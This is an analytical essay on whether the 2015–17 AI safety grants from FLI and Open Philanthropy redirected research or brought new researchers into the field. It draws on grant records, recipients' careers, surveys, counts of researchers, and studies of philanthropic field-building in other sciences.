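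The workshop also continued after its first sponsor stopped helping to set it up. It ran again that December at NIPS, another leading conference, with 29 papers and co-sponsorship from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Hadfield-Menell and David Duvenaud of Toronto, who had not led FLI projects, had joined the organisers. *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* returned to ICML in 2017 with a similar programme. A workshop costs little, and Steinhardt had been interested in the problem since at least 2013, so he could probably have organised something like it without the grant round. Finding five colleagues from both camps by mid-2016 would have been harder.

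### Old research under a new name

By 2017, Open Philanthropy had become somewhat more worried about relabelling, in which researchers use a safety grant for work they had already planned.

A professor with six weeks' notice of the grant round and the prospect of $60,000 a year had good reason to look for a way to connect their current research to safety, rather than begin a new line of research. FLI's rules allowed this because any project on making AI more robust was eligible.

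Several papers on FLI's list continue earlier work. Stefano Ermon of Stanford and his co-authors analysed a way to estimate probabilities in complicated models using random hash functions, a technique he had published on in 2013. Brian Ziebart of the University of Illinois at Chicago studied predictions from unrepresentative samples, as he had in 2014. André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon extended a logic for proving facts about computer-controlled physical systems, which he had been developing for most of a decade. He had also helped to write the 2015 proofs about aircraft collision-avoidance software.

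Platzer continued his earlier work without relabelling it, since his research was already about safety before FLI existed. The question is whether the grant helped him produce more proofs, or produce them sooner. Ermon's research is less closely tied to safety. He argued that existing methods couldn't rule out completely unexpected behaviour by a self-driving car and that inference with guaranteed accuracy would help, but a great deal of basic research would help too.

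The oddest paper on the list comes from Russell, whose concern about AI's goals is clearly sincere. He and Aijun Bai published a method that groups similar situations together so that a planning program can look further ahead. This makes the program more capable, and FLI had said it didn't want to fund that kind of work. The grant did cover "metareasoning", or how a machine decides what to think about, so the paper was partly on topic. Still, it is ordinary AI research, even if it is counted as one of 43 safety papers.

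Some winners said the money would let them do something new. Francesca Rossi, then president of a major international AI conference, said in Kumar's press release that the programme filled a gap in international funding. Dietterich said his grant would "launch work" on situations that a system's designers hadn't anticipated. His methods were partly old, since he had already worked on anomaly detection, including a project to find insider threats in a company's computer records. The new use was to have an AI system look for anomalies in its own situation, act cautiously when it found them and ask people for help. The grant appears to have redirected his research modestly, which was probably a common effect.

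The round also leaned towards the reliability strand, where relabelling is easiest. Going by titles and summaries, about eight of the 32 research projects dealt mainly with the goals or values of advanced systems, or with keeping these stable as the systems changed themselves. Those projects received about $1.2 million, a quarter of the money for research projects. When FLI opened a second competition in December 2017, it limited the subject to the safety of AGI because it considered near-term safety research more firmly established by then.

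### Five winners, before and after

**Daniel Weld** is the clearest example of an old interest that the round revived. He was one of the two computer scientists who called in 1994 for research on stopping robots from harming people. He then spent most of the next two decades on other subjects, such as software that extracts facts from web pages. In 2015 he won $200,000 for a University of Washington project on planning programs that, in the words of the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, can't "distinguish between good and bad side effects of their actions". Concern about the problem had evidently not been enough to make him pursue it for 20 years, but the money wasn't the only new factor, because AI had also become far more capable. His best-known later work in this area is on making AI systems' decisions intelligible to people, which has more to do with reliability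 than with the problem he described in 1994.

**Owain Evans** of Oxford would almost certainly have done similar work without the round. He won $227,212 to infer people's preferences from their behaviour without assuming they always act rationally. Someone who procrastinates, for example, doesn't necessarily value delay. Evans had co-written research on inferring people's goals as early as 2009. He and two colleagues released a paper on the project's subject in December 2015, about three months after most FLI projects were due to start, so they must have begun much of the work before the money arrived. He has stayed in alignment research since.

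**Stefano Ermon** moved away from the subject of his grant. He won $250,000 to work on inference with guarantees, but his group became much better known for generative models, including a 2019 method that helped lay the foundations for modern image generators. He later co-founded a company that builds language models on related principles. In 2023 he co-wrote the paper that introduced direct preference optimisation, a popular way to train chatbots on human preferences without a separate reward model. It would be a stretch to credit FLI with that paper, which came eight years after the grant, when the subject had obvious commercial value.

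**Long Ouyang** won $99,750 to improve program synthesis, in which a user gives a few examples and the computer writes a program that fits them. Such tools tend to be literal. Asked for a word that starts with *a*, one might return just "a". Ouyang wanted to use findings from the psychology of language to help the computer work out what the user meant. Seven years later, he was the first author of OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which described training a language model to do what its users intended, though a sceptic in 2015 could easily have taken his project for ordinary research with a safety label. The grant may have brought him into contact with people who worked on alignment, or he may have reached OpenAI through his interest in language, and the dates are consistent with both.

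Katja Grace was already running AI Impacts when the grant round opened. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) reported that $8,700 from FHI would support the project until September and $49,310 from FLI would support it for another year. Together the grants covered one part-time researcher, with a little left over for workshops and the website. She wrote that AI Impacts was "no longer in urgent need of support", which implies that it had been before. Without the FLI grant, it might have shrunk or paused, unless another donor from the same circle had stepped in.

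These five careers are too few and too unusual to represent all 37 projects, but they show that a grant's title can be a poor guide to its recipient's later work. The grant that looked least like alignment research went to someone who later became a leader in that field, and a project with "robust" in its name went to someone who soon became famous for other work.

### The applicants who lost

FLI turned down about 260 applicants, and their later careers would be better evidence of the grants' effect than those of the winners. But FLI promised applicants a confidential review, GiveWell said it couldn't share rejected proposals, and academics seldom advertise the grants they failed to win. No follow-up of the rejected applicants appears to have been published.

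The competition may even have discouraged some rejected applicants from working on safety later. GiveWell worried that rejection would demoralise talented applicants in this way, and gave this as one reason for adding money to the round. More than 200 people were eliminated in the first stage, so even a small effect of this kind could have cancelled part of the gain from funding the winners.

FLI's files could settle much of this. They should contain the panel's ranking, which would let a researcher compare the eight or so projects funded because of Open Philanthropy's money with the unfunded finalists ranked just below them. The full proposals would also help to measure relabelling, since in each one the applicant explained, before the award, how the project fitted into research already under way.

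## Did the money bring in people who would not otherwise have come?

The grants may have mattered more for bringing people into the field than for what the recipients published, because a student who took up AI safety in 2016 could spend a whole career on it and train others. Open Philanthropy had this in mind when it funded Stuart Russell's new centre at Berkeley, its largest grant to a university in the period.

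### A centre at Berkeley

Open Philanthropy hoped that the Center for Human-Compatible AI would make it much easier for curious researchers to learn about safety, and that some would make it their career. It also thought that people already in the field could spend more time on safety, and that a well-funded centre at a major university would secure the subject's place within AI research.

Russell was concerned about AI risk before the grants. The 2009 edition of his textbook included a warning that a machine could do harm by pursuing a badly specified goal, and in 2014 he wrote a newspaper article with Hawking and others about the risks of advanced AI. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, described him as an increasingly strong advocate of safety research. Open Philanthropy knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks that concerned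 it.

But he didn't have enough money for a centre. His other grants were about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust, the last spread over ten years. He had already committed most of this money, or soon would. He estimated that a centre could spend $1.5–2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy understood that he wouldn't announce one without substantial new funding. Its grant of $5,555,550 came to about $1.1 million a year, or 56–74% of his estimate for the first year.

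The length of the grant also mattered, because an American doctorate takes about five years. A professor with five years of funding can promise to support a student to the end, whereas FLI paid its longer awards one year at a time. Students could also come to the centre at Berkeley to study how machines might learn human values without first having to find an adviser willing to supervise the subject. The centre's senior members included the psychologist Tom Griffiths, two computer scientists from Cornell and two from Michigan, so students could find supervisors outside Russell's group.

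Without this grant, the centre would probably have opened later or smaller, if at all. Russell had applied to NSF for $7–10 million over ten years, but the competition was stiff and he couldn't expect a decision until well into 2017. Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else who might soon provide a large sum. Even with the grant, it gave only a 50% chance that in two years the centre would both spend at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

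Open Philanthropy evidently remained satisfied. It added $200,000 for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in 2019, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019). In January 2021 it renewed its support with a grant that Good Ventures lists at $11,955,246 over five years, more than twice the original amount.

Some of the centre's best-known students would have worked on alignment anyway. Hadfield-Menell was already Russell's student and had written the cooperative-learning paper before the centre opened. The centre mattered more to Rohin Shah, who spent the first years of his doctorate on software that writes programs, then decided to change subject because of arguments from effective altruism. He could make the change quickly because Berkeley had a group he could join. He joined the centre in 2017 and later became a leading safety researcher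 at Google DeepMind.

### University grants and the AI fellowship

Open Philanthropy's grants to Berkeley and Montreal together provided about $1.7 million a year. At an illustrative $80,000 per student per year, including fees and overheads, that would pay for about 21 students if the universities spent it on nothing else. That is a large number for a field in which perhaps 30 people had worked in 2015. But both groups already had students and other funders, so the number of extra people was certainly smaller.

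In 2018 Open Philanthropy started a fellowship for doctoral students in machine learning. It came too late to count among the grants of 2015–17, and a funder that had decided in 2015 to wait a few years could have begun with the same programme. The fellowship is still useful evidence because Open Philanthropy published short biographies of the fellows.

Open Philanthropy's criteria for fellows were academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning, and an interest in making the long-term, large-scale effects of AI a central focus of their research. Fellows decided for themselves which research was most valuable, and Open Philanthropy planned to bring them together once or twice a year. The figures below come from announcements by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, including Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019), Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2020), and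 the later notices for 2021 and 2022.

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Approximate total over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | more than 180 | $1,245,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | more than 175 | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | more than 380 | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 5 | more than 397 | $1,300,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | not given | $1,840,000 |

The five classes had 41 fellows and cost about $9 million, or about $220,000 per fellow. The 2022 class looks cheap partly because FLI paid half the cost of some fellows, as Open Philanthropy noted. In the first four years, fewer than 3% of applications succeeded. So by 2020, hundreds of students were willing to say they were interested in the long-term effects of AI, though some may only have wanted the money.

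The first class shows how hard it is to find anyone such a programme brought into AI research. Six of the seven were already doctoral students and the seventh was about to start. Chris Maddison was a research scientist at DeepMind and had helped found its AlphaGo project. Jon Gauthier had spent time at Google Brain and OpenAI. Noam Brown had created Libratus, the first AI to beat top human players at no-limit poker.

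The fellowship could still have influenced what they studied. Three fellows worked on topics close to the reliability strand: Aditi Raghunathan on provably reliable learning systems, Felix Berkenkamp on robots that learn safely, and Ruth Fong on explaining neural networks. All three had chosen these subjects before they won the fellowship. Brown later joined OpenAI and worked on models that reason at length before they answer, which was mainly an advance in capability.

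Most doctoral students in computer science already have funding from their adviser or university. When an outside donor takes over the cost, the adviser can spend the money on someone else. The extra person the fellowship brought into research may therefore have been a student Open Philanthropy never met, working on something unrelated to safety.

### What people said had drawn them in

The most detailed evidence about recruits comes from a survey that Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020. According to Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*, it covered people who did or were interested in "longtermist" work, which aims to improve the far future and includes biosecurity and community-building as well as AI safety. Advisers in each area recommended people whose careers looked unusually valuable and who had come to their attention since about mid-2017. Of the 242 people invited,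 217 answered. Each could claim $200 for completing the questionnaire, which probably took about three hours.

The first questions were open-ended. Respondents listed whatever had raised their expected positive impact above that of people with a similar background, such as siblings or classmates, and then chose the four most important. They later rated 34 named organisations, written works and meeting places on a scale from "hindered a lot" to "helped a lot", and chose the three that had helped them most.

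Among the 34, organisations received 60–70% of the credit, books and other writings 20–30%, and local groups and online forums 10–20%. When Rose used the open answers and counted conversations with particular people, organisations' share fell to about 40%, while individuals received 30%, written works 15% and groups 10%. On most measures, the strongest influences were the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, FHI, and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer.

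Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when respondents saw its name in a list, but only thirteenth or fifteenth when they had to name influences unprompted. Respondents knew who was asking, and many depended on Open Philanthropy's grants, so the bias should have been in its favour. Its low rank in the open answers is therefore fairly good evidence that people seldom thought its money had drawn them in.

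Most of what drew respondents in would have existed without the 2015–17 safety grants. The books were already out, and FHI and 80,000 Hours were already running. The median respondent first encountered these ideas in 2015, before FLI's grant winners had spent much. But people tend to remember the book that changed their mind better than the donor who funded their first employer. Someone who read *Superintelligence* in 2015 and joined a donor-funded institute in 2018 would probably name Bostrom as her influence, even if she would have gone into finance without that job.

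Some respondents also had more than one route in. At least 13 said they had discovered two parts of this world separately, for example Yudkowsky's writings and effective altruism, and learned only later that they were connected. Nobody had asked about this, so the real number was probably much higher. Such people would still have come if one of those influences had been missing.

The survey's sample limits what we can conclude from it. Open Philanthropy's advisers recommended people they knew, and some advisers worked for organisations on the list. A Google engineer who came to safety because her models kept failing would be unlikely to appear, so the survey exaggerates the share of people who arrived through effective altruism. Rose warns that it mainly records success stories and includes few people who left the path or never started on it. Some answers were also inconsistent. In a sample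 of 50, about a fifth named one organisation or work among their top factors and later ranked a different one above it.

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* offers a partial check, since it was larger and open to anyone in effective altruism. Respondents most often chose personal contacts, 80,000 Hours, GiveWell and local groups as influences. Rethink Priorities also found that, among those who got involved in 2020, 17.1% had first heard of the movement from a personal contact and 16.5% from 80,000 Hours. Many of these people cared mostly about poverty or animals, but the pattern is similar enough to suggest that Open Philanthropy's selection didn't create it.

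### How many researchers were there?

If the grants recruited many people, the number of researchers should have grown. The available counts use different definitions.

| Date | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2014 | 1 | Full-time technical researchers at MIRI |
| March 2015 | 4 | The same |
| 2015 | about 50, later judged too high | Full-time technical safety researchers, from a model |
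| 2019 | about 110 | People who published on the subject |
| 2022 | about 300 | Full-time technical safety researchers |
| 2025 | about 600 | The same |

The last two figures come from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which also counts about 500 people in non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, in 2025. For the technical count, it lists 70 organisations and estimates each one's full-time staff from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. The count covers work explicitly aimed at AI safety, including interpretability. It leaves out most academics who study reliability for other reasons, and many company employees who work on safety part of the time.

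Such estimates depend heavily on judgement. The 2022 version of *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* cut its figure for one organisation, Epoch, from ten people to four in response to readers' comments. One reader also asked for a new count of FLI, whose team page listed only about two people as researchers. The technical count, by contrast, has mostly been too low. One reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for earlier years, and calculated that the true number for 2025 might be 50–100% higher than the count, or between 900 and 1,200.

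The split between companies, universities and non-profits is even less certain, because the author sorted organisations by research topic instead of by employer. The list counts 30 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of the total, but one reader thought its team had more than 40, and another was surprised that the list counted so few researchers there and at Anthropic. Transformer gives no percentage but reports that companies and non-profits increasingly do the work, while universities do less of it.

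The series is almost useless for the years around the grants, because the model assumes that every organisation has always had its present number of staff. DeepMind therefore contributes 30 safety researchers from its founding in 2010, years before it had a safety group. A reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people in the whole field, and the author agreed that 50 was too many. Any sudden rise that the grants caused in 2016 or 2017 would not show up in the series.

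The later figures can't show whether the grants brought in new people either. In the author's model, technical staff grow by 21% a year. If the grants brought the field forward by one year, there would have been about 500 researchers in 2025 without them, instead of 604. If they instead added 20 people in 2017 who never recruited anyone, the difference in 2025 would be 20, or about 92 if those 20 attracted others at the field's general rate of growth. All of these differences are smaller than the possible error in the count.

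The timing of the growth is also ambiguous. Numbers rose slowly until about 2020 and then much faster. Students who started doctorates with grant money in 2015–17 would have finished around then, but GPT-3 also appeared in 2020 and made powerful AI seem much closer.

### Would the laboratories have hired them anyway?

People who could win a fellowship with odds of one in forty could also find work in industry, and some in the first class already had. On this view, the donors funded people who would have joined DeepMind or OpenAI anyway, as Krakovna and Leike joined DeepMind.

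The objection is strong for AI as a whole but weaker for alignment. Companies hire for the projects they have, and in 2016 only two laboratories had safety teams. Without a centre like Berkeley's, a talented student would more likely have joined a team working on games, translation or image recognition. Donors couldn't compete with companies on pay. According to Transformer, the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary for OpenAI's technical staff. But donors could give students several years to choose a subject before an employer assigned them one.

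That freedom mattered less at first, because the laboratories also allowed much of it. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that there was still room for research with no obvious commercial use, even as the business grew. From about 2022, the companies became stricter about what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee described a large review process in which most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than accuracy. He said that people avoided projects they didn't expect to be able to publish.

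Some people trained at universities also joined the companies' safety teams. Shah, for example, went from Berkeley to DeepMind. Hiring someone already trained saves a company years. Without the donors, the laboratories would probably have hired about as many people, but fewer of them would have arrived with several years of experience in alignment research.

Others used their training outside the companies. Adam Gleave, a fellow in the 2022 class who did his doctorate with Russell, founded the non-profit FAR.AI. Donors made it possible for people like him to study the companies' systems without working for them, so the money wasn't necessarily wasted even if they could have taken jobs there.

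A new post was more likely to change what someone worked on in 2016, when few students had heard of AI safety, than in 2026. Transformer reports that by 2026 applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, had risen about twentyfold in three years, and that it was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. A grant made that year would mostly affect which of many willing people got a place.

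### Did donors make the field narrower?

Funders may also have shaped the field by choosing people who thought alike. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues treat the people around effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk research as a single "epistemic community" with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They argue that it sustains itself through web forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a university group, get careers advice from the same community, and then learn from its forums which research matters.

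Transformer, which is closer to the field, makes a similar criticism. It describes funders, laboratory staff and non-profit researchers who live, work and date within a few small circles, so that groupthink can pass for truth. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for an independent research team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. Many researchers also publish first on LessWrong, where outside specialists seldom review their work. Some language researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer how a network works internally, keep rediscovering existing methods.

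Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability misguided and blames it partly on grantmakers and Anthropic's leaders. Grants don't explain the enthusiasm very well, since interpretability was the area with far more papers than would be expected from its grants. Company salaries and student interest may have done more to make it popular.

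Most of this criticism concerns a later period. By Transformer's count, Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024, over four times what it gave to AI safety between June 2016 and October 2017. The early university grants, if anything, broadened a very narrow field. In 2014 it consisted mostly of MIRI and FHI. By 2017 it also included professors at Berkeley, Montreal, Cornell and Michigan, who published at ordinary conferences and had reputations to lose among colleagues who didn't share their worries.

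Other funders would still have influenced the field if there had been no philanthropic donors. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* introduces a journal issue whose editors think that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science can publish. If they are right, then without the donors, companies would have had even more influence over which safety problems people studied.

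However, the evidence on recruitment supports the critics. Rose found that university groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40–55% of the credit respondents gave to local groups. Open Philanthropy built the survey sample by asking trusted people to name others they knew, the recruitment method that Transformer criticises. Neither the funder nor its advisers would easily notice a capable researcher outside these circles.

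Some people may have stayed away because of who was paying and recruiting. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how one feels about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Russell's centre was an attempt to overcome that reaction. To work out how many researchers the money added overall, one would have to subtract those who were put off, but nobody has counted them.

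## What happened when philanthropists seeded other research fields?

No one can observe how AI safety research would have developed without the grants, but donors and governments have paid scientists to take up new subjects many times before. Economists have compared scientists who won such money with similar ones who didn't, and historians have studied several fields in which a foundation was an early funder.

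### What a grant adds to a scientist's output

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, studied every application for a standard research grant that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) received between 1980 and 2000. NIH is the main public funder of American medical research. Its reviewers score each application, and it mostly funds from the best score downwards until the money runs out. Applicants just above and just below the funding line have proposed work of nearly equal quality, so any difference in what they publish afterwards is probably due to the grant. Because NIH sometimes funds applications out of order, Jacob and Lefgren used each applicant's position relative to the line to predict who would get a grant, rather than simply comparing winners with losers. They then measured how the predicted difference in funding affected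 publications.

An NIH grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%, so the same scientist would have published about 14 papers without it. In an earlier working paper, Jacob and Lefgren suggest that a scientist who loses an NIH grant may shift to another source of funding. Unsuccessful applicants could also revise and resubmit their proposals. The estimate therefore measures the effect of winning this particular grant, and having no money at all would have a much larger effect.

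The result applies to applicants near the funding cutoff, who may respond differently from the strongest applicants. It is also based on counts of papers and citations, which don't measure whether a grant changed what the papers were about.

The working paper also covers fellowships for recent PhD graduates. They too published about one more paper, but for them this was an increase of about 20% because they published less to begin with.

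Jacob and Lefgren's small estimate for established scientists plausibly applies to the FLI winners who worked on reliability, since NSF and DARPA were funding similar topics. It is probably too low for people who wanted to study the goals of very capable systems, because they had far fewer other funders to apply to after a rejection.

### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

FLI wanted to draw researchers into areas new to them, so the cost of getting a researcher to change topics matters more here than the cost of a paper. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated the cost of switching from NIH calls for proposals on set topics. Each call set aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow subject, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children (Myers 2019, *Scientist led or mission oriented*).

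Myers used software to compare the vocabulary of each scientist's earlier publications with that of the call, giving more weight to rare terms, and then looked at who applied. If scientists apply to calls far from their own work only when the award is large, he can infer how much money it takes to get them to change topics. His model also accounts for how many rivals a scientist expects. According to the American Council on Science and Health's summary of the working paper, scientists treated one more competitor as equivalent to losing about $80,000 of award money.

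Getting scientists to change research direction was expensive. According to the working paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a change of one standard deviation requires four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. Most people would consider this a small change. In the online appendix, Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Her closest next project might be a dengue vaccine in the same species, and an average one might be a DNA vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV. He estimates that she would want about four times the expected funding to choose the DNA vaccine project over the dengue one.

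Scientists' decisions to apply for funding depended much more on how closely a call matched their existing work than on how much money it offered. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile.

Myers also compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. After the award, winners published more than losers (16–24% more, according to ACSH), and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

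One weakness is that the study uses vocabulary to measure changes of subject, and a scientist can change her words more easily than her research. Another is that NIH often uses these calls to fill gaps that scientists have left. If they avoided those topics because they disliked them, the estimated price is too high for a subject they find attractive. Myers also found that scientists who pursue targeted grants may be productive enough to more than offset the extra cost.

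Studies in Europe also found that the changes are small or temporary, but they differ from Myers on the cause. In *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, Madsen and Nielsen used a sample of 10,475 British researchers in physics, engineering and bioscience to match those whose grants had a theme set by the funder with others who had proposed their own aims. Researchers with themed grants changed their interests slightly more, and both groups tended to return to their old subjects when the money ended. In *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, Mancuso and Broström (2026) followed applicants to the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research and comparable researchers who hadn't applied. Applicants moved towards the subject of the call more than non-applicants did, but those who lost moved about as far as those who won.

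The Swedish result may mean that writing a proposal changes what a researcher does next, or that the people who apply are already moving in that direction. Mancuso and Broström don't claim to have separated these explanations. If writing a proposal changes a researcher's direction, FLI's call for proposals could have influenced even the applicants it turned down, but if applicants were already moving, the money had little to do with even the winners' change of subject.

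*Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) suggests that researchers who leave familiar areas for targeted funding may also produce less influential work. It cites an earlier conclusion that the most effective way to promote a topic is to fund the people already working on it. In 2015 hardly anyone was working on alignment, so a donor who followed this advice would have given mostly to MIRI and FHI.

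### How much redirection could $7 million buy?

Myers estimated that a scientist would want about $4 million to make a 30% change in her research. At that price, the whole $7 million FLI round could have redirected 1.75 scientists. Using his figure of an extra $1 million a year, the round could have redirected about two, since $7 million spread over three years is $2.3 million a year.

A computer scientist needs less money than a medical laboratory, so the ratio may apply better here than the dollar amount. NSF's small grants in computer science at the time paid up to $500,000 over three years. If the ratio holds, redirecting one person would have taken four times that, or $2 million, and $7 million would have redirected three or four people.

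But about 300 people applied. The money averages $23,000 per applicant, less than 1% of the price Myers estimated. Even the average award for the 32 research projects, $149,000, was only about 4% of that price. If his estimate applied to computer science, almost nobody would have changed direction for so little, so nearly all the applicants must have proposed work close to what they were already doing. The relabelling that worried Open Philanthropy accounts for some of these applications. Some applicants had already wanted to work on the subject and needed only a little money to begin.

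Changing subject was probably easier in machine learning than in medicine, too. Myers notes that single pieces of equipment in a biomedical laboratory routinely cost more than $100,000. A student who moved from image recognition to adversarial examples could keep the same computers, software and public datasets. Deep learning had already pushed many researchers to learn new methods, so they were doing much of the work of changing subject anyway.

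Rising industry salaries had the opposite effect. OpenAI's pay for one new researcher was several times the annual budget of many FLI projects, so a grant couldn't keep a researcher who wanted to leave a university for a company. NIH applicants seldom faced such a large gap between a grant and an outside salary.

It is hard to say how these differences balance out. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* notes that there is little causal evidence on how funding affects the direction of research, and that most of it comes from the health sciences. The number of people the FLI round redirected could easily be several times Myers's figure of two, but it is unlikely to be anywhere near 300.

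### Did the Rockefeller Foundation create molecular biology?

Economists can measure what happens to scientists in established fields, but a donor who helps start a new field may have effects that comparing applicants can't reveal. Historians have argued for decades about one such donor.

In 1932 the Rockefeller Foundation put the mathematician Warren Weaver in charge of its natural sciences division. He thought biology was ready for the methods of physics and chemistry, and he moved most of the division's money into it. He called this work "molecular biology" in the foundation's 1938 annual report. The foundation spent about $25 million on the programme in the United States between 1932 and 1959, by the historian Lily Kay's count. A dollar in the 1930s bought about as much as $17 did in 2015, so this was a far larger commitment than the FLI round. Most of the scientists who won Nobel Prizes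 for molecular biology in the 1950s and early 1960s had received Rockefeller money at some point, and Weaver's admirers gave him much of the credit for the field.

Robert Kohler's *Partners in Science* (1991) describes a partnership in which Weaver picked subjects and people far more actively than earlier foundation officers had, but depended on what good scientists were willing and able to do. Kay's *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993) puts more weight on the foundation's power to steer research. She connects the programme to the trustees' hope for a science of human behaviour that could help manage society. In her account, the foundation favoured expensive instruments, large cooperative groups and the study of proteins, especially at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). It rarely had to give orders, because the leading scientists it funded shared much of its outlook.

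Pnina Abir-Am was more sceptical, arguing in a 1982 article that Weaver had mainly paid to bring physicists' techniques into biology, which did little for the new ideas that became the basis of molecular biology. The foundation had also turned down a more original plan for an institute at Cambridge, proposed by the biochemist Joseph Needham and his circle. Robert Olby and other historians replied to her in the same journal two years later. Olby defended Weaver's support for the chemist Linus Pauling and for William Astbury, who studied fibres with X-rays.

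Individual careers support both sides. Theodor Svedberg had built his ultracentrifuge, a machine for separating large molecules, in the 1920s, so in his case Weaver gave a new name to existing work. Pauling had made his reputation with the structures of minerals and other crystals, and turned to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, after Weaver made it clear that the foundation was interested in biology. Max Perutz was studying haemoglobin at Cambridge when the Nazis took over Austria and his family could no longer support him. A Rockefeller grant let him continue from 1939, and he shared a Nobel Prize in 1962 for determining the protein's structure.

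Part of the dispute is about what "molecular biology" means. The foundation paid for much of the field's early growth if the term means using physical methods to study large biological molecules, but its preference for proteins looks like a detour if the term means studying how DNA carries genetic information. Similarly, the FLI round looks more important to someone who counts reliability research as AI safety than to someone who counts only alignment.

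### What Open Philanthropy learned from other fields

Open Philanthropy also looked for precedents. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) chose cases mainly because they resembled AI risk research as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016 and had good sources available. He had run MIRI before joining Open Philanthropy, so he had firsthand experience of a small, unfashionable field.

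He studied bioethics most thoroughly. American doctors had long been the accepted authorities on medical ethics, but from the 1960s heart transplants and scandals over experiments on patients raised questions that most of them preferred to avoid. Theologians and philosophers took up these questions full-time, and foundations paid many of them. Rockefeller money helped start the Hastings Center, the first major institute in the field. The Kennedy Foundation paid for the second, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. When courts and government commissions needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s, they could turn to the bioethicists. In 1972 no American medical school that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% did.

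Muehlhauser estimates that the funders spent $10–20 million on all this from the late 1960s through the 1970s. His impression is that the field would have grown much more slowly without the early philanthropic money, but he says this is hard to know for sure.

The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, points out that European doctors faced the same new technologies as American doctors. Their professional societies kept control of medical ethics, and bioethicists remained less important in Europe than in the United States. So the need for ethical advice didn't by itself produce a powerful new profession. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from American doctors' neglect of the subject and how much from American foundations' money.

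Muehlhauser examined the other fields more quickly. He describes his impressions of them as even more likely to be mistaken.

| Field | Who paid | What the money did | Muehlhauser's view of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and economics | The John M. Olin Foundation and other conservative foundations, at least $4.45 million in 1985–89 | Programmes at leading law schools | One organiser, Henry Manne, accounts for much of the early success |
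| American geriatrics | The John A. Hartford Foundation, $451 million by 2012 | Centres, doctoral students, training and curricula | Little doubt that growth would have been much slower without the foundation |
| Neoliberalism | Businesses and wealthy individuals | Academics and think tanks | The ideas' benefit to rich backers may be the biggest reason for success |
| American environmentalism | Mostly many small donors, with early capital from foundations | New campaigning organisations | Largely grassroots growth, helped by luck |

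Most of the funders used obvious methods, such as paying for workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres. Muehlhauser concludes that these methods often work, but that fields differ greatly in how much of their growth comes from deliberate effort rather than outside events. In the 1970s, for example, high inflation and unemployment discredited the neoliberals' rivals just when the neoliberals had an alternative ready. Donors can pay people to prepare for such events, as the funders of bioethics did, but usually can't cause them.

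### A field that donors kept alive but couldn't establish

Molecular nanotechnology is the proposal that tiny machines could build almost anything by placing atoms one at a time. Eric Drexler popularized it in a 1986 book, and small groups of enthusiasts have promoted it ever since. Muehlhauser reports that philanthropists did the most to sustain it. When the US government set up a large national nanotechnology programme, it mostly left Drexler out and funded more feasible work in chemistry and materials science, which came to be called nanotechnology instead.

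The simplest explanation for the failure is that the machines may not be possible, at least with any technology now in sight, and Muehlhauser accepts that this could account for all of it. He also noticed that the advocates had sought public attention before doing much technical work, and had spoken dismissively of chemists. The chemists resented the publicity and kept the advocates out. He saw the same pattern in cryonics, in which people are frozen just after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Its advocates quarrelled with the scientists who study living tissue at low temperatures, and only about 250 people had been frozen in some 50 years. He is very unsure whether the quarrels made much difference in either field.

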